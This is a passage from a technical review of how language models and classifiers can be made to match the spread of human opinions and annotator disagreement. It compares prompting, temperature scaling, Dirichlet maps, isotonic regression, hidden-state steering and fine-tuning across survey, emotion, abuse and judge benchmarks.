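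The weakness may also not come from RLVR itself. Four of the five RLVR-style models were smaller models trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It's also unclear whether newer reasoning models have the same weakness. In BehaviorBench, GPT 5.6 Sol's stated distributions had an average rank of 3.9 among 17 models, compared with 7.3 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

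### Examples, explanations and language

Meister and colleagues showed each model the five most similar questions with the group's real distribution of answers to each, and the error fell for every model except GPT-3.5. These examples also reduced stereotyping. Models that simulated Democrats from a persona alone answered "very unlikely to read" for 13% of books on average, while real Democrats gave that answer 33% of the time. With examples, the models came much closer to the real Democrats' answers.

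The study of reasoning used a less informative set of five examples, four on which annotators agreed and one on which they didn't. These helped on hate speech but increased the error on chatbot preferences in every comparison. The results may differ because Meister and colleagues chose examples to suit each question and included the full distribution of answers.

Written explanations can also supply information about an item. Chen and colleagues gave two models the reasons four expert annotators wrote for their labels on language-inference items, then compared the models' next-token probabilities with the answers of a hundred people. When they prompted Mixtral with one expert's reason and label at a time and averaged the results, its TV fell from 0.342 to 0.232, which was closer to the hundred people than the experts' labels alone. Llama 3 70B improved much less, from 0.260 to 0.245 at best.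 The method needs four careful explanations per item, so it suits a small set of important items better than a large dataset.

Translating the prompt often helps for surveys in other countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to state the distribution of answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Prompting in the language of the country's own questionnaire brought the models' answers closer to that country's in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The benefit was smaller for the newest model, GPT-5, when the prompt already named the country. For Germany, GPT-5 scored 0.913 in both English and German, while GPT-4's score rose from 0.874 in English to 0.894 in German (1 is a perfect match).

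### What prompting costs and what it can't supply

Asking a model for percentages takes one call and requires no training, human answers or access to the model's scores, but checking the percentages does require human answers. In Jang and colleagues' study, the stated percentages put more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong answers, and the reply gives no reliable sign of which questions are affected. A researcher therefore can't tell whether the estimate is accurate for a population that nobody has surveyed.

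The result also depends on wording that should be irrelevant. When Liu and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's score for China was 0.795 with the questions in English and 0.847 with the same questions translated into Chinese. A researcher should try several wordings and report how much the answers change. Choosing the wording that best fits the known answers is a form of training, so the final test needs questions that weren't used to make that choice.

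Stated percentages also don't show how any individual would answer a set of questions. A program can draw an answer from them, as Meister and colleagues suggest, but separate draws don't preserve the links between a person's opinions. Suppose half of a population supports two policies, the other half opposes both, and the model correctly states 50% support for each. If a program draws the two answers independently, about half of the simulated people will support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

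The program could include each simulated person's earlier answers in the next prompt and ask for new percentages each time. This would preserve the correlations between answers if the model predicted them accurately, but it requires a separate call for each person and question, which removes the main advantage over personas.

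## Correcting the outputs of an unchanged model, and how much retraining adds

Researchers with enough human answers to check a model's distributions can also use those answers to correct them. Post-hoc calibration fits a formula that makes the model's probabilities more accurate without changing its weights. The simplest formula has one parameter. In several studies, this kind of correction achieved most of the improvement that retraining did, but in others it left much of the error.

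### Temperature scaling on one comment

Suppose three of five raters call a comment's hostility moderate and two call it severe, while a classifier gives moderate a probability of 95%. Temperature scaling raises each of the classifier's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the same as dividing the classifier's scores by T before applying the softmax.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Brier score |
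|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters | 0% | 60% | 40% | |
| Model | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0.252 |
| Model, T = 2 | 8% | 76% | 16% | 0.092 |
| Model, T = 3 | 14% | 64% | 22% | 0.053 |
| Model, T = 4 | 18% | 56% | 26% | 0.055 |

A temperature of 3 removes about four fifths of the error. Higher temperatures keep adding probability to "mild", which nobody chose, so the error starts to rise.

In practice, researchers have to use one temperature for the whole dataset. They usually choose the value with the best log score on labelled items, and the result depends on whether the labels are majority votes or the share of raters who chose each answer. Fitting to majority votes brings the model's confidence roughly into line with how often it picks the majority answer, but it treats a comment that split raters 3 to 2 like a unanimous one. Fitting to the raters' shares aims directly at human calibration.

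Temperature never changes the order of the answers within an item. With two possible answers, it also can't change how items rank by confidence in their top answer. With three or more, that ranking occasionally changes. At T = 2, the top answer's probability falls from 60% to 46% in a 60/20/20 prediction, but only from 58% to 54% in a 58/42/0 prediction.

### Corrections with more parameters

Bias correction fits one number per answer, the average gap between the model's share for that answer and people's. Inoshita and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini chose "disapproval" for Reddit comments 18 percentage points more often than people did. The correction subtracts that excess from the model's disapproval share for every comment. This can make another emotion the top answer for a comment, but it hardly changes which comments rank highest for disapproval.

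For each answer, isotonic regression fits a curve that converts the share the model gives that answer into an estimate of the share of people who choose it. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. If people choose disapproval 10% of the time on comments where the model gives it 40%, the curve turns 40% into 10%. It can give two comments the same share, but it can't reverse their order, apart from small changes when the shares are rescaled to sum to 1.

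A Dirichlet map lets each answer's new probability depend on the model's probabilities for all the answers:

$$p'_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\Big(\sum_j W_{kj}\log p_j + b_k\Big)$$

With three answers, a Dirichlet map has 12 parameters: nine weights, W, and three constants, b. Temperature scaling is the special case where the constants are zero and each answer's score depends only on its own log probability, with a weight of 1/T. The extra parameters help when disagreement is lopsided. In the Instagram data of Bisharat and colleagues, 96% of the dissenting labels on comments with a "mild" majority were "moderate", but 27% of those on comments with a "severe" majority were "mild". On the comment in the table, T = 3 with constants of −1.5 for mild and +0.5 for severe would give 3% mild, 62% moderate and 35% severe, which is close to the raters' shares. Fitted constants, however, have to suit every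 comment. A Dirichlet map can reorder answers and items, and researchers can fit it to majority labels, shares or single ratings.

Other methods link the model's rating to human ratings. A basic linear link uses only the model's top answer. It gives all items with the same top answer the same prediction, the average of their human labels, so it discards any ranking among them.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a latent variable instead, an unobserved score z for how much people like a reply. The probability that a person's rating is k or lower is

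$$P(Y \le k) = \sigma(\alpha_k - z)$$

where the cutoffs α are the same for every reply. The judge's own score is βz + γx, where x holds features such as the reply's length. The researchers convert the judge's probabilities into a score, then fit the other parameters to ordinary human ratings. With only 20 to 320 labels, the method improved on the raw probabilities of six judges, even without the features. Without them, the ranking of replies stays the same as long as β is positive. With them it can change. All six judges scored long replies lower than people did, so if two replies get the same score from the judge, the correction ranks the longer one higher. But z is the only thing that varies between replies. Two replies with the same z get the same predicted spread, even if one divides people and the other leaves them all lukewarm.

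Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, match the judge's scores to human scores by their positions in the two overall distributions. If 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human scores are 2 or lower, a 3 from the judge becomes a 2. The method needs only one human score per item. Across five datasets and four judges, including GPT-5, the median Wasserstein distance between the two distributions fell by 28%. The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494, because the method can't reorder items. Matching the overall distribution is also a weaker goal than human calibration. If every reply split people evenly between 1 and 5, a judge that gave half the replies a 1 and the other half a 5 would match the overall distribution perfectly but be wrong about each reply.

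### What an output correction can't recover

Apart from the version with features such as length, all these corrections use only the model's output. If a model gives two items the same probabilities, they still have the same probabilities after the correction. The best a correction can do is to return the average human distribution, q̄(p), of all the items for which the model's output is p. The model's squared error therefore has two parts:

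$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q-p\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar q(p)-p\|^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|q-\bar q(p)\|^2}_{\text{missing information}}$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% on two items. People split 90/10 on the first and 50/50 on the second, so the model's average Brier score is 0.16. The best correction that uses only the model's output changes both predictions to 70%, which halves the average to 0.08 but makes the first prediction worse. Only a method that can distinguish the items, such as retraining or another method that uses their text, can reduce the error further.

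Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration, so correcting the model's outputs can remove it. If it was the main problem, retraining adds little. Retraining can help more when the outputs don't distinguish items that raters disagree on from items they agree on, provided the text contains clues to the difference.

### Small classifiers for abusive comments

Bisharat and colleagues measured how much each step adds. They used 9,553 Instagram comments, each labelled by five people, and compared the models' predictions with the shares of raters who chose mild, moderate and severe. They trained versions of DeBERTa, a small encoder that doesn't generate text. Each test used comments from threads not used in training.

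| Model and correction | Brier score | Total variation distance | Removable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0% |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 0.263 | 50% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 0.237 | 58% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to the raters' shares | 0.144 | 0.233 | 67% |
| Trained on the raters' shares, with the same map | 0.137 | 0.228 | 70% |
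| Noise floor | 0.069 | | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the removable error was removed, meaning the error above the noise floor. The noise floor is the score that even a perfect forecast would get against five labels. The researchers computed it from the observed shares, which makes it too low. Correcting for five raters raises it to about 0.086, and with that floor the map removes 72% of the removable error instead of 67%.

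When both models had the map, training on the raters' shares instead of the majority label lowered the Brier score by only 0.007. Without the map, the model trained on shares scored 0.155, worse than the corrected majority-label model. The small advantage with the map appeared with all five random seeds, and also when the researchers withheld one rater's label from both training and correction and tested against it. They found no clear benefit on the 487 comments with a "severe" majority, which matter most to a moderator.

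Part of the map's advantage over temperature scaling comes from the labels it was fitted to. Fitting a single temperature to the raters' shares instead of the majority labels lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.161, more than half of the improvement from temperature scaling to the full map. A lookup table that used only the model's top label scored 0.154, better than either temperature even though it ignored the model's confidence. A correction with about a thousand parameters reached 0.143, so the 12-parameter map was close to the best that the model's outputs allowed.

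Much of the remaining error seems to be noise or missing information. For the model trained on shares, the map raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement only from 0.117 to 0.143. A moderator could therefore use the corrected probabilities to estimate how opinion divides on average, but not to find the comments that divide people.

Bisharat and colleagues also tested two language models without training them on the task. With the 12-parameter map, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.160. Qwen3.6-27B improved from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the 0.144 of the corrected classifier, which had been trained on thousands of these comments.

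### Other datasets, and the labels of men and women

The researchers repeated the comparison on EPIC, where raters decide whether a text is ironic, and ConvAbuse, where they rate abuse on five levels. The table shows the share of the removable error that each step had removed.

| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to raters' shares | Map and training on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
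| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The map added nothing to temperature scaling on either new dataset. EPIC has only two possible answers, so the map can adjust little that a temperature can't. With ConvAbuse's five, it needs 30 parameters and may have overfitted. The paper concludes that calibration recovers most of what is recoverable. On ConvAbuse, calibration achieved most of the error reduction that any tested method did, but more than two thirds of the removable error remained after every step.

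EPIC also records each rater's gender. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, but the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of them. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since each verdict comes from only some of a text's raters. The table compares each model with the men's and the women's labels separately.

| Model | Brier score, men's labels | Brier score, women's labels |
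|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With the map | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the raters' shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

The map reduced error for both men and women, and training on the shares reduced it slightly more. Women's error exceeded men's by 0.037 with the map and by 0.038 with the training, and the difference between those two gaps could be chance. A single model gives one distribution per text, so it can't match both men and women when they disagree about that text. The women's higher error may also be partly noise, because a group with fewer or more divided labels has a higher noise floor. To narrow the gap, a developer would need a model that predicts each group's ratings separately.

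### Changing a language model's hidden states

Lyu and colleagues ran a broader comparison with generative models used as judges. Their own method, human-residual steering, leaves the weights unchanged but alters the computation between two layers:

1. Run the judge up to a chosen layer and take its hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer passes on, at the end of the prompt.
2. Use a small linear function of the hidden state and the judge's original rating scores to compute, in most cases, eight coefficients.
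3. Multiply eight learned directions by these coefficients and add the result to the hidden state.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the probabilities of the ratings.

Training adjusts only the directions and the linear function, using individual human ratings. The loss is the ranked probability score for ordered scales and cross-entropy for other labels. The hidden state contains information about the text, so steering can distinguish items that have identical outputs without it. Moore and colleagues' probes predicted human disagreement better from activations than from outputs, which gave some reason to expect steering to help.

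On 14 benchmarks, the researchers compared steering against both output corrections and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with their own version of the two-part loss that Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed for LLM judges. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from the human ratings for Qwen2.5 7B on four of the benchmarks, and the average over all 14.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature | Dirichlet map | Steering | Fine-tuning |
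|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries (SummEval) | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Language inference (ChaosNLI) | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Preferences between code (HelpSteer3) | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
| Sentiment (DynaSent) | 0.342 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.269 |
| Average of 14 | 0.565 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.338 |

On average, the Dirichlet map was the best output correction and gave 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The remaining 17% may be a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears, because most of these benchmarks have only three raters per item and sampling noise inflates every distance in the table.

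The difference between the benchmarks is consistent with the two-part error formula. About 85% of the human ratings for consistency are 5s, so a map that moves probability to 5 removes most of the error without distinguishing between summaries. On sentiment, the judge's outputs started closer to the human ratings, and the map reduced the distance by 0.018, while fine-tuning reduced it by 0.073.

The judge's ranking of items shows more directly that steering and fine-tuning both recovered information about individual items that the original outputs lacked. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the average rank correlation between the judge's mean rating and people's was 0.449 before correction, 0.579 with steering and 0.630 with fine-tuning.

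Steering also did better than the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons across four judges, but its lead depends on the measure. In the one run that Lyu and colleagues compared by KL divergence, the Dirichlet map was closer to the human ratings than steering was on 8 of the 14 benchmarks.

Fine-tuning trained about 88 times as many parameters as steering (10.1 million against at most 115,000), but on HelpSteer2 it took only 210 to 240 minutes, against about 189 for steering, including all the preparation. On ChaosNLI, steering took more than twice as long as fine-tuning. Steering also slows the judge down afterwards, because every item has to go through the upper layers twice. Neither method works with a commercial model whose provider allows no access to its internals.

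### Emotions: a large gap after correction

Corrections helped much less with the emotion labels that Inoshita and colleagues studied. They fitted three corrections and tested them on Reddit comments not used in the fitting. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels, which isn't comparable with the distances in the previous table.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
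|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same dataset scored 0.299, well below the scores of all the corrected language models. Isotonic regression cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but raised it for Qwen, whose average shares were already closer to people's.

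Part of the failure arises because the researchers estimated each distribution by counting 40 sampled answers per comment. If an emotion never came up, its estimated probability was zero, and no temperature can change that, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Missing information probably explains more. Across comments, the models' shares for gratitude, which people often express with the word "thank", correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, which readers have to infer from context, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.18. Adjusting the models' shares with a rising curve can fix the average for realization but can't identify which comments express it.

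The comparison with RoBERTa doesn't measure the effect of retraining exactly. RoBERTa is a different model, and it may have seen some of the test comments in training, since they come from the same dataset. Inoshita and colleagues didn't try a Dirichlet map, which would need 812 parameters for 28 emotions. A better test would compare a fine-tuned version of one of the four language models with the corrected version of the same model.

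### Surveys: when the correction ignores the model

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) corrected the survey answers of 15 models. For each combination of survey, model and prompting method, they fitted a regression that uses the share the model gives an answer to predict the share of people who chose it. Each regression covered all answers and demographic groups. They tested the regressions on new questions, using a score based on Wasserstein distance in which 100% is a perfect match.

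The correction raised the score in 94.8% of cases, by 16.3 percentage points on average. For the five main models, prompted without demographic details, the score rose from 64.0% to 84.6% for sampled answers and from 80.1% to 85.1% for stated percentages. This removed most of the advantage that stated percentages had over sampled answers.

Some of these gains probably involved almost no information from the models. On the World Values Survey, 9 of the 15 corrected scores for those prompts were exactly 80.3%, across four different models. Different models are unlikely to get identical scores unless the correction has stopped depending on their answers. This would happen if the regression returned the same share for every option, because rescaling would then always produce an even split. It would also help explain why one to ten examples were often enough to fit the correction. Ruling this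 out would require comparing the results with an even split.

A shared correction can also make predictions worse for groups that the models already matched well. On questions about science and health, the average score rose from 74.1% to 84.9% for Central America and Mexico but fell from 85.6% to 82.6% for Australia and New Zealand.

Kambhatla and colleagues didn't compare their correction with retraining. In Jo's test on OpinionQA with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a single temperature gave a little over half the improvement that fine-tuning gave.

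### How many labels each method needs

With few labels, a simple correction can do as well as retraining. When Lyu and colleagues used 100 training items from each of three benchmarks, the correction, a Dirichlet map, did best on two. On sentiment, its Brier score was 0.501, compared with 0.505 for steering and 0.510 for fine-tuning. With 1,000 items, the order reversed, with fine-tuning at 0.451, steering at 0.482 and the map at 0.491. Every method also used the full validation set, so each needed more labels than these training counts show.

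Output corrections stop benefiting from more labels sooner because they have so few parameters. Subasic and colleagues found that using the whole pool of labelled items instead of a tenth of it reduced the average error of methods fitted in one go by only 4.3%. Bisharat and colleagues got the same Brier score, 0.146, whether they fitted their map to one label per comment or to all five. A company that has collected only single labels can therefore still fit a map to the shares of people who give each rating, but it needs several labels on some items to measure how well the map's outputs match those shares.

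Corrections work better when they are fitted to labels from the task itself. Lyu and colleagues fitted corrections to one benchmark and applied them to another, across seven benchmarks with five-point scales. With the Dirichlet map, the average ranked probability score (lower is better) was 0.732 after transfer and 0.489 when the map was fitted to the target benchmark, compared with 1.096 without correction. Steering and fine-tuning transferred less well, scoring 0.850 and 0.786.
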